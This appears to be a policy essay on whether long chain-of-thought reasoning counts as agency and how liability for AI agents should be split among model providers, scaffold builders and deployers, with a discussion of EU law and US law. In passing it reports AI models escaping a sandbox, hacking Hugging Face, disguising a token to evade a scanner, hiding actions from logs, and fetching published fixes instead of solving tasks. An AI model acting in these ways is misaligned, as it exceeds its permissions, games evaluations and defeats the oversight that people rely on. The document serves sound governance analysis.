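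Long reasoning looks a lot like an agent's loop, except that nothing from outside can correct the model. If the model is reasoning about a protein, for example, it can catch an arithmetic error but will probably miss a mistaken belief about the protein.

Training strengthens these habits. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) cites earlier findings that models have some of the core abilities before any reinforcement learning but need a lot of it to use them reliably. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A small amount of extra training in habits such as verification and backtracking led to much larger gains from later reinforcement learning, even in models that had initially lacked these habits.

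Developers who reward correct answers are therefore also likely to reward trying again after a failure. This persistence is limited, since it lasts for one problem and operates only on text. More of it isn't always better, and *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* recommends that developers check whether a reasoning habit correlates with correct answers before they reward it.

### When tool calls move inside the chain

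In the earliest agents, a scaffold controlled when the model thought and when it acted. By contrast, OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini how to use tools and to reason about when to use them. Its example was a question about how California's summer energy use would compare with the previous year's. The model could search for utility data, write code for a forecast and draw a graph, and it could search again if the first results were poor. It typically did all this in under a minute.

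OpenAI's system card, which documents the models' safety testing, describes them as using tools "in their chains of thought", for example by cropping an image partway through their reasoning.

In *Agent models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "agent model" for a model trained to mix reasoning and tool calls until a task is complete. They call its switching between thought and action "active", whereas a model that follows a preset workflow switches passively.

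Their formal description treats the whole process as a sequence of decisions. The state consists of the starting environment, the task and all the text so far. Every token the model generates counts as an action, whether it belongs to a thought, a tool call or the final answer. A tool's reply is text that the model did not write. On this description, set-up A is the same kind of process as set-up D without the tool calls. That doesn't prove that a text-only model has goals, because the same mathematics would fit any program that writes text one piece at a time.

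Zhang and colleagues then tried to train acting into a small reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They used questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia pages, with a search engine as the only tool. The training had four steps:

1. The model saw 1,500 pairs of examples that began identically and then diverged, with one searching and the other continuing to reason. This taught it when to search.
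2. It learned from 5,000 worked examples with searches and 1,000 without, so that it would not forget how to reason unaided.
3. It learned to predict what the search engine would return, which let it practise without a real one.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for exactly correct answers in the right format, in some versions with imagined search results and in others with real ones.

Across six sets of questions, the original model answered 11.8% correctly without tools and 15.2% when a scaffold prompted it to search. The best trained version reached 33.9%. The original model succeeded mainly on tasks that needed one or two searches, while the trained versions stayed fairly accurate on tasks that needed five.

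Most of the gain came from the worked examples, which brought the model to 32.0% before any reinforcement learning. A version whose reinforcement learning used only imagined results reached 31.7%, so learning to act doesn't need much live practice, although its earlier examples included real searches.

One result supports the view that reasoning and acting are separate skills. With the same scaffold, a 7-billion-parameter model without special reasoning training scored 19.6%, while the reasoning model scored 15.2%. Skill at reasoning carried over to acting only after the model was trained to act. The models were small and search was the only tool, so larger models may behave differently.

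In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4, one of the stronger models, at its highest effort setting on 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, science, data tables and web research. It averaged 68.4% as a text-only model and 78.3% with three tools: a search engine, a web browser and a Python sandbox.

### The case that a model can predict without pursuing goals

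The most developed argument for separating long reasoning from agency is the "Scientist AI" proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and others describe a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. One of its intended uses is AI research, since they consider it particularly dangerous to have agents help build smarter AI.

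In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into a more formal argument. They distinguish forecasting what agents will do, including their lies and plans, from choosing one's own outputs to influence events. A model could in principle become very good at forecasting without trying to influence events.

The design has three stages:

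1. **Rewriting the data.** Software converts ordinary text into statements about who said what. *AI Safety* (2026), which places the design within a wider set of safety measures, gives an example. A company's claim that its product is safe enters the data as evidence that the company said so, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question. The purpose is to have the model explain people's goals instead of imitating them.
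2. **Prediction.** The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It can also reason at length. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor scores each one.
3. **Release.** Ordinary code decides what to do with the predictions. Before it releases an answer or takes an action, it asks the Predictor how much more likely this would make a specified harm than doing nothing. If the increase exceeds a threshold, it withholds the answer.

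The central requirement is that developers may not reward the Predictor for anything that happens in the world after it answers. This rules out reinforcement learning towards outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the model according to how their released predictions turned out. Scientist AI's separation from agency therefore depends on how its developers trained it, and it may reason for any length of time.

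The main safety result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group the Predictors that random initialisation could produce by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

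They argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many wrong safety judgements that fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training points towards the dangerous versions.

Those numbers are a difficulty because they are invented, and nobody has measured C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training could favour dangerous Predictors through accidental correlations. R could also be much larger if the harmful errors barely affect how well a Predictor fits its data. They suggest testing whether the signals available during training could pick out a stand-in set of dangerous models from others that fit the data equally well.

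The 2026 work is mainly theoretical. It sets requirements for the software that rewrites the data but does not supply a finished algorithm. The guarantee does not cover human misuse, prompt injection, honest mistakes, or the safety of any agent built on top of the Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues also answer the objection that an AI must run experiments and look things up to be useful. They would let the system search, query databases and run code if this reduces its error on the current question and if the results reach the Predictor only as information. They want people, or code that people can audit, to decide what to look up. Much of set-ups B and C could pass this test, but o3's training would not, because OpenAI had the model practise with tools and rewarded it based on the outcomes.

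Scientist AI therefore supports the claim that long reasoning and agency can be separated in principle, though in a kind of model that developers don't currently sell. It offers little reassurance about current commercial models, because Bengio and colleagues suspect that a model trained to imitate human writing picks up human drives, and that training on human approval makes this worse.

### Measuring agency inside the model

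Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, would keep today's models and control their agency directly. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, they treat agency as a property independent of intelligence, and object that benchmarks of agents measure the two together. They divide agency into three dimensions:

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever the task at hand requires.
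- **Independent operation** is how far it can proceed on reasonable assumptions without asking a person.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal by changing strategy when its first approach fails.

Their method builds on work by Chen and colleagues, who found that simple classifiers could read a language model's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and income level. Adjusting the model's internal activity along the same lines changed the estimate. Boddy and Joseph want to do this for agency with "sliders". At chosen layers of the network, the software would apply

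h ← h + αv

where h is the model's internal activity, v is the direction that a classifier has linked to, say, persistence, and α is how hard to push. A second classifier would read the current level of persistence, and a controller would adjust α until that reading matched a target between −1 and 1. They argue that a model would find it harder to fool a reading of its internal activity than a test of its behaviour.

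The paper reports no results, and Boddy and Joseph say the approach still needs testing across different fields and types of agent. Goal persistence may be a problem for their hypothesis. A model that backtracks after a failed proof changes strategy while keeping the same goal, which is close to their definition of goal persistence. If reducing a model's persistence made it worse at mathematics, agency and reasoning would not be independent in the way they suppose. If the model stayed as good at mathematics but gave up sooner on getting past a blocked website, that would be good evidence for their hypothesis. The experiment looks feasible for anyone with access to a model's weights.

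Independent operation is harder to attribute to the model alone, because the scaffold also determines how often the system pauses for human input. A slider that can reduce agency can presumably increase it too, so regulators would need to know who controls the slider.

### The case that goals come with competence

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems built as tools tend to become agents, for economic and technical reasons. A system that only advises has to wait for a person, so a competitor whose system acts by itself will be faster and cheaper. A system also learns and solves problems better if it can choose what to look at, what to compute next and which experiment to run. Those choices are actions, even when they change nothing outside the computer.

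On this view, the chain of thought is already an early form of agency, because the model decides how to spend its effort. GPT-5.4 gained roughly ten points from tools, and Guo and colleagues found that models did far better on puzzles when they had a solver. Both results fit the argument. But Gwern's economic reason concerns what people will choose to build, and laws are often meant to stop people from building what is profitable. The technical reason is harder to dismiss, although Bengio and colleagues would try to answer it by putting the choices in code outside the model.

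Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the ability to complete long tasks goes together with wanting things "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that the system keeps steering towards some outcome, whatever it may or may not feel. Long tasks bring surprises, such as a supplier going out of business halfway through. A fixed script fails at that point, so a system that still succeeds must have noticed the problem and found another way, which looks to an observer like wanting the result. Soares considers it close to a contradiction for an AI to get good at such tasks without showing more of this behaviour.

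The argument that long reasoning is already a form of agency is persuasive about behaviour within a task. A chess program plays towards a win from almost any position and against almost any reply. But it doesn't try to stop anyone from switching off the computer, so pursuing a goal within a task need not lead to pursuing goals beyond it. The more worrying conclusion also requires that the system's aims carry over into other situations.

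Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, rejected that step. He predicted that AIs could do long tasks, such as writing a novel with foreshadowing, without general goals that persist across situations. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels at least as good, in blind comparisons, as a random novel from an American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, a system "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. He expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that prompt a model to plan, criticise its plan and carry it out.

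Others in the exchange objected that the whole disagreement was about what "tool-like" meant, and nobody had defined it. Turner replied that a bet needs only a rough judgement, and suggested polling AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. The deadline has passed, but without an agreed measure, even excellent AI novels would not show who was right about goals.

Writing a novel is also only a weak test of Soares's argument, since nothing outside the text gets in the writer's way. It resembles set-up A, where a model can work for a long time without encountering anything unexpected from the world. Turner's expectation about scaffolds is also somewhat out of date, because OpenAI and others have since trained models to decide for themselves when to act.

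Another participant suggested a compromise, using a calculator as an example. A calculator turns inputs into outputs and has no preference about the rest of the world, but someone can build it into a larger machine that does pursue an outcome. So whether one sees a tool or an agent depends on where one draws the boundary. He thought that models trained only to predict text mostly fit the calculator description, while models trained by reinforcement learning on rare, distant rewards do not.

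### What reinforcement learning does to planning

If training for success makes models plan further ahead, that gives some support to Soares's side. Deng and colleagues measured this in May 2026. They built a model that writes its plans in a fixed form, so the plans are easy to count. At each turn, the model decides whether to make a new plan, continue an old one or act directly. A plan lists the current situation, a proposed action and the expected result, and may continue for several more actions.

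The researchers began with an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 30 billion parameters, and trained it on 10,787 worked examples. They then applied reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and proper formatting but not longer plans.

To see what the reinforcement learning had changed, they compared the model before and after it on 330 questions, 30 from each benchmark, and ran every question three times:

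| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns without a plan | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Turns with a plan of two or more steps | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Correct answers | 66.6% | 72.8% |
| Reasoning tokens per question | 4,925 | 5,414 |

The average length of a plan rose by 22.8%, while the share of turns with a plan rose by only 2.0 percentage points, from 84.4% to 86.4%. The paper's abstract calls the second increase a percentage, but its introduction calls it percentage points, which matches the table. Plans lengthened most on science questions (32.7%) and least on web research (20.9%), where the results of an action are harder to predict.

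This is modest evidence that training on outcomes lengthens planning even when nobody asks for it. The plans were still short after training. About 71% of turns had a one-step plan, and the longer plans covered only a few more tool calls on the same question. Deng and colleagues did not measure whether the model had goals, or whether any goal carried over from one question to the next.

The design limits the result in other ways. The study covers one model, which had learned to plan in this form from worked examples, and the researchers had capped the plans in its web examples at two steps. They counted the plans that the model wrote, which may not match the computation that produced its actions. They also gave it tools throughout, so the study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on text-only problems would lengthen plans too.

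A second comparison in the paper suggests that longer reasoning differs from longer planning. Deng and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning to two 8-billion-parameter models, one that had learned to plan in the structured form and one that reasoned freely. The free reasoner's output grew longer during training, but its accuracy peaked halfway through and then fell. It finished at 47.6%, compared with 56.2% for the planner, which used about a third fewer reasoning tokens. A law that limited chain-of-thought length to limit planning could therefore restrict the worse planner more.

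### What set-up A shares with set-up D

The table compares the two set-ups.

| | A, text only | D, outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets subgoals, checks and backtracks | Yes | Yes |
| What can correct it | Its own weights and earlier text | Also replies, prices and rejected orders |
| Can find facts newer than its training | No | Yes |
| Can change its situation for later | Only through notes to itself | Also by gaining an ally, an account or a delivery |
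| Effects outside the computer | Only through the reader | Direct |
| Training in multi-step work with tools | Yes | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues tested how much less accurate a model's answers are when it can't look up recent facts. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, questions that each needed three connected facts. Without tools, it answered 61.5% correctly on older, popular topics but only 7.8% on sports news too recent to be in its training data.

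The model in A also can't act on any persistence it learned in training. Without tools, the persistence that got OpenAI's long-running model out of its sandbox could only have produced more text.

This is enough for someone worried about wrong orders and leaked formulas to permit A, whether or not its reasoning counts as agency. Someone worried about A's goals has less reason to be satisfied, because removing its tools does not remove any goals it learned in training. A capable model with goals of its own could still write a misleading report, and a chemist might act on it.

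The first worry leads to limits on tools and outside effects, which leave today's reasoning models available to the biotech company. The second leads to limits on training like those for Scientist AI. If applied strictly, these limits would also exclude the model in set-up A, because its developers used reinforcement learning to prepare it for work like that in set-up D.

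## Who is responsible when outside software supplies the agency

Limits on training apply to the company that trains the model. But a drug company might rent a model from one firm, buy a scaffold from another, and then connect them to an email account and a supplier. The agent exists only once the drug company combines these parts, so a law that restricts agents has to specify whether the model firm, the scaffold firm or the drug company must comply.

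Responsibility depends largely on how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The law should probably start with scaffold builders if a good scaffold makes a weak model dangerous, but the model matters more if it is dangerous with almost any scaffold.

### How much a scaffold adds

In ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same model's best scores in September 2026 as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

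Both harnesses show Astra the game and pass on its moves, but they differ in what Astra keeps from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also returns Astra's hidden reasoning with each request and condenses the history when it gets long, but gives Astra no hints about the rules.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
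|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made a large difference under the Standard harness but hardly mattered once Astra could keep its earlier thinking. A law that limited reasoning time would have had little effect on the stronger set-up, which depended on memory.

OpenAI had found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model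 produced a sixth as much output.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize published the Astra results itself. For a rule, it matters more that OpenAI designed both features, trained its models to use them and offers them through its own interface, so the outside software mostly just had to switch them on.

Some scaffolds use even less of a model's ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34% with a general-purpose one. The gap was nearly 48 points for o4-mini.

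Other studies found that better scaffolds add little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial products with METR's own plainer scaffolds by resampling the results many times. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop in about half of the samples (50.7%). With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. One reason may be that these products are designed for a person to check in. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, even though there was no user to respond.

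Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three coding scaffolds. They also repeated identical runs, which most earlier comparisons did not do, because a model doesn't solve the same tasks every time. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else, and 36 to 38 with the other two scaffolds, which are full products. Some models were exceptions. OpenCode, one of the full products, trailed by eight to nine points on one Qwen model but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 on a DeepSeek model.

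How much a scaffold helps also depends on the task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Model* that, on bug repair, an elaborate scaffold added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for a stronger model. On open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, only the more capable models could make good use of the scaffold.

These findings fit together if a scaffold can waste a model's ability much more easily than it can add to it. Every scaffold that METR and Liu and Han tested gave the model a working loop, tools and a record of its work, whereas the Standard harness discarded reasoning that Astra had learned to rely on. A customer who wants an agent therefore needs only a decent scaffold, which anyone can download, and most of the agent's ability comes from the model provider. Open-ended work is the exception, and the drug project is probably closer to that than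 to bug repair.

Scaffolds also change how well a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on banking conduct rules. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a scaffold with a reviewer, but 82.1% in one where it had to search for the bank's policy. It was the most compliant of the four models in the first scaffold and the least compliant in the second. The evidence that scaffolds affect models differently was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the result needs repeating. If it holds, a provider that tests its model in one scaffold learns little about how the model behaves in another.

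### What a model provider can see and stop

Model providers are an attractive target for regulation because there are few of them and every request from a customer's agent passes through their servers. They can refuse an account, cap the number of tool calls or suspend a customer whose agent starts probing other people's systems. They also chose to train their models for use in an agent loop. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds using the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

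Anthropic used this power in January 2026, when it blocked outside programs, including OpenCode, that had been posing as Claude Code so that their users could run Claude on a flat-rate subscription. Developers could still connect OpenCode to Claude through Anthropic's API and pay by use, so the dispute was about price, not safety. But the block showed that a provider can identify which scaffold is calling its model and shut it out, at least until the scaffold gets better at hiding its identity.

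The episode also shows a danger in legally requiring providers to police outside scaffolds. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which competes with OpenCode, and such a duty would let a provider justify excluding its competitors. A regulator would therefore have to require published conditions that also apply to the provider's own products.

A model provider also can't tell whether a customer's "place order" tool reaches a real supplier or a simulation. A customer who loses access can switch to another model and keep the same scaffold. Liu and Han, for example, ran Claude Code with other vendors' models through a compatibility layer.

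### What only the builder and deployer decide

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the scaffold, the software around a model, determines which tools an agent has, when it stops, how it recovers from errors and what it remembers. On this account, a rule aimed at the model misses most of what makes a system safe or unsafe in use. Small fixes to the scaffold can also let the model do things that earlier tests never showed, and a provider can't foresee every fix.

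Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a leading model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database is highly agentic. They want regulators to look at instructions, permissions, sandboxes and the code that runs the loop.

In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had web access, and in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub instead of working out its own. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Removing that permission solved the problem without changing the models, and a deployer can do this while a provider usually can't.

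However, Osmond and Jego's claim that an agent's intermediate steps are "inherently unforeseeable" by the original developer seems too strong. A developer that weakens a model's refusals and tests it on hacking can foresee that it may hack something, even though nobody could have predicted the exact route OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face. Their account also assumes that people write the scaffold. When ARC Prize gave Astra a code sandbox in another harness, Astra wrote its own planners, search programs and, for harder games, small software libraries, none of which the harness's builder had chosen.

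The drug question shows what each company could do that the others couldn't.

| Company | What it controls | What it probably can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model reacts to a blocked route; whether the account stays open | Whether "place order" reaches a real supplier |
| Scaffold builder | Default approvals, spending caps, network rules | Which tools and accounts customers will add |
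| Drug company | The supplier, the budget, who signs | Whether the model will look for a way around the limits |

A rule that binds only one of the three companies relies on the goodwill of the other two. Making all three responsible for everything would be no better, because a scaffold builder can't retrain a model that escapes from sandboxes.

### Why open weights remove the provider's lever

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The developer then cannot suspend users' accounts or inspect their requests. *Humans are the real AI risk*, a commentary in SC Media, concludes that accountability shifts towards whoever deploys the model, and calls for the law to make this explicit.

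Liu and Han ran two Qwen models this way. In the better scaffolds, the stronger model solved 78–79% of 445 mostly ordinary programming tasks, compared with 93–95% for Claude Opus 5.5 on most of the same set. On the 45 hardest tasks, it solved at most 20, while Opus solved 36 to 38. A customer whom every closed provider has refused can therefore still build a useful but noticeably weaker agent, and nobody can switch it off remotely.

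Modifying an open model makes responsibility harder to trace. One company may publish the weights, another may train the model further on tool use, and a third may package the result with a scaffold. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October warned that liability may be harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model.

Moving all responsibility to deployers would overlook the decision to publish the model, which only the developer can make and which can't be reversed. A law could therefore require the developer to test the model in a competent scaffold before release. Companies that rent out computing power could enforce some limits after release, but they generally know much less about a customer's agent than a model provider does.

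### How the EU divides the duties

*AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model creates two regulated objects under the AI Act, the model and the system. Three roles follow:

- **The model provider** documents the model and tells system builders what it can and can't do. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk.
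- **The system provider** develops the agent and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the use is high-risk, it must manage risks, test the system and design it so that people can oversee it.
- **The deployer** uses the agent in its work. For high-risk uses, it must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the agent.

One company can have more than one role. If the drug company writes its own loop, it is both the system provider and the deployer.

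Osmond and Jego argue that this division collapses when a deployer wraps an open-weight model in a loop and connects it to a live database. The roles stay clearer than they suggest, because the deployer has made a new system and becomes its provider. The model's legal position barely changes. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a new model provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A scaffold uses none, so it can transform what a model does without creating new duties at the model level, unless the Commission considers access to tools when it designates models under Annex XIII.

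The duties are also limited when the use is not high-risk, as with the drug project. But if the company used the same agent on job applications, it would have all the duties of a high-risk provider, even if it had bought the agent from someone else.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent chooses which other agents to use while it runs. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes an agent from company X that hands a job to an agent from company Y, which calls one from company Z. No person chose that combination, and the deployer may not know that Z was involved. The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer picked the parts in advance. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records of such hand-offs before a serious accident forces courts to improvise.

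*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that a system provider begin with a complete inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows and connected systems. This is sensible for a finished product, but the builder of a general scaffold can't list tools that its customers haven't connected yet. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

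### Who pays for the damage

The AI Act mostly sets duties and leaves compensation to other laws. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, but only individuals can claim under it, so a chemical supplier left with a dozen wrong orders would have to rely on contract or negligence.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq notes that defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault, and that the statute doesn't create strict liability, meaning liability without carelessness. Srinivasan adds that the statute doesn't specify which of three companies is responsible when their agents interact.

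The same analysis summarises a paper from Stanford's CodeX centre by Daniel Gervais and John Nay. They argue that a court can attribute an AI system's conduct to a person or company without treating the system as a legal person, much as courts already attribute intentions to corporations. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat the conduct as intentional:

- How far the system went beyond what a person directed.
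- Whether it kept pursuing an objective across obstacles.
- Whether its design encouraged people to rely on it.
- How hard its behaviour is to explain.
- Where someone deployed it.

This answers the objection that nobody intended the harm, but it doesn't show which company is more responsible. The agent's persistence comes largely from the provider's training, the deployer chooses the setting, and the gap between instructions and conduct could come from either company or from the scaffold. A court could find all five factors in the drug agent's behaviour and still not know whom to charge.

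*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, ties liability to control. It borrows from British law on self-driving cars, which shifts responsibility from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer while the car drives itself. The paper sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would mostly remain liable at the lower levels, and liability would move towards developers as users lose control, with strict liability possible at level 5.

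The proposal groups everyone who builds the model, the scaffold or other functions as "the developer" and would often hold them jointly responsible. A victim then needn't work out which of them was at fault, but the companies must divide the liability among themselves, usually through contracts that the strongest one drafts. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term doesn't bind an injured outsider who never signed it, but it can determine who ultimately pays.

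A greater weakness is that users can often set the level of autonomy themselves. The owner of a self-driving car can't normally make it more autonomous, but a Claude Code user can quickly switch off the permission prompts. If liability depended only on autonomy, switching off these safeguards would shift liability to the developer. Interface recognises this and says users should still be responsible for careless choices about which agent to deploy and how to oversee it. It also notes that British regulators must authorise a self-driving car before it goes on the road, but that nobody authorises agents. A liability rule for agents modelled on the car law would therefore lack the check that makes it reasonable to trust the car.

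Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would place more responsibility on the developer. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, he argues for rules like those for keepers of wild animals, who must pay for injuries even if they were careful. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit on the job, but AI systems are not employees, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's staff were negligent. That is hard when no one has established what counts as reasonable care in testing a frontier model and OpenAI holds the evidence.

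Extending the employer's rule to AI would not solve this. Weil compares an agent to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer is too rough at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. A model that hacks a company to score well on its assigned test resembles the rough bouncer. A model that pursues a goal its developer never intended resembles the bouncer who left his post. The developer might therefore escape liability in the case that safety researchers fear most, whereas strict liability would cover both cases.

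Responsibility is easy to assign in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI trained the models, ran the scaffold and set the task. If the drug company had removed the safeguards from a rented model, strict liability would make the model's provider pay for the company's recklessness. The provider would need a right to recover the money from the deployer, and perhaps insurance against deployers that can't pay.

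Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential liability gaps remain, especially for model developers. The developer is the party furthest from the harm and the easiest to shield by contract. Congress may narrow the gap for hacking through the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, the Act would expose both the companies that build agents and those that run them to civil and criminal liability.

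### The autodialler precedent

American courts have faced the question of whether to classify a device by what added software could make it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts the use of an "automatic telephone dialing system" to call mobile phones without the recipient's consent. The Act defines this as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce numbers, using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. The caller owes $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

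In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that "capacity" included what equipment could do after someone modified it or added software. Otherwise a telemarketer could buy a dialler without the forbidden feature and add it later.

In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), a federal appeals court in Washington set that reading aside. Under it, most American adults in effect had an autodialler, because an app could turn any smartphone into one. A person who got an acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texted a party invitation could have broken federal law. But the court did not limit "capacity" to a device's present functions. It thought it more useful to ask how much it would take to make the device an autodialler, from flipping a switch to rebuilding the equipment.

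The Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialler in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had received login alerts by text from Facebook, though he had no account there. The Court held that a system is an autodialler only if it has the capacity to store or produce numbers using a random or sequential generator. Facebook's alerts went to particular numbers linked to accounts. The Court did not settle what "capacity" means. Duguid had suggested that human involvement could separate ordinary phones from autodiallers, but the Court replied that all devices need some, and declined to decide "how much automation is too much".

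By the appeals court's measure, the leading commercial models need little work to become agents, because their developers trained them to use tools and a short software loop is enough. The small reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues started with needed more work, including retraining as well as a scaffold. A test of how much work remains would therefore identify models that developers have prepared for agency, which is more precise than asking whether a model could ever become an agent.

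It would also treat the text-only report in set-up A as the product of an agent, just as the FCC treated a phone without the app as an autodialler. This is less absurd for AI, because a duty on model providers would fall on a few companies that know what they are selling, while the FCC's reading exposed millions of ordinary callers to penalties. A court would probably still object if the duty were a ban.

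*Duguid* shows the opposite risk. The narrow reading gave businesses certainty, but it also exempted many modern diallers because they call from stored customer lists. A law that classified a model by what the provider ships would fail in a similar way, since the provider could ship a model that only outputs text and leave customers to add the loop.

In his dissent from the 2015 ruling, FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly proposed avoiding the problem by applying the Act only to calls made with the autodialling function, whatever else the equipment could do. The appeals court noted the idea without deciding on it. Applied to AI, it would restrict whoever runs the model in a loop, but not the chemist's report. The provider would have a lighter duty based on the model's capacity, such as testing any model that needs only a short loop to become an agent.

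## Whether rules on deployed agents can be checked

A duty on whoever runs a model in a loop is useful only if someone can later establish what the loop did. For deployed systems, the evidence is mostly software logs of details such as which tools the model called and who approved an order. Each possible line between reasoning and agency depends on a different record, and the companies that hold these records often have reasons to keep them private.

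### The record behind each rule

| Rule | Record that would show a breach | Who holds it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on actions | Log of tool calls, including those of helper agents | Whoever runs the scaffold; the model provider has the requests | A script that sends 1,000 requests may appear as one call |
| Limit on tools | Tool list, network rules and account rights, with the date of each change | Deployer | Settings show what the company granted, not what the model reached |
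| Limit on irreversible effects | Saved earlier states and the results of attempts to restore them | Deployer and whoever the change affected | A successful restore doesn't show who had already read the change |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what the screen displayed | Deployer | A click looks the same whether or not the person read the request |
| Limit on running time | Start, stop and restart times | Whoever runs the scaffold; the provider's bills give a rough second view | A restarted job can look like a new one |
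| Rules on harm | Incident reports | Developer or deployer | Nobody reports what nobody noticed |

In set-up D, the drug company holds nearly every record that could show it broke the rules. It might delete a log after something went wrong, or lose it innocently, since many systems discard old logs to save space. But the supplier has its own copy of the order, the email service has the 40 messages, and the model provider has the requests that led to them. If the supplier received two orders and the company's log contains one, the inspector knows the log is incomplete.

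Set-up A has no such outside source of evidence. A model that only reasoned would leave an empty log of tool calls, but so would a scaffold that ran tools without recording them. To confirm that the model had no tools, an inspector would need the network records of the computer that received its text, because a script there could have been running commands from the answer.

The agent is a third party that might tamper with the evidence. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a token to get it past a scanner, and METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. The software that writes the log therefore has to run where the agent can't tamper with it.

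### Authorisation enforced outside the model

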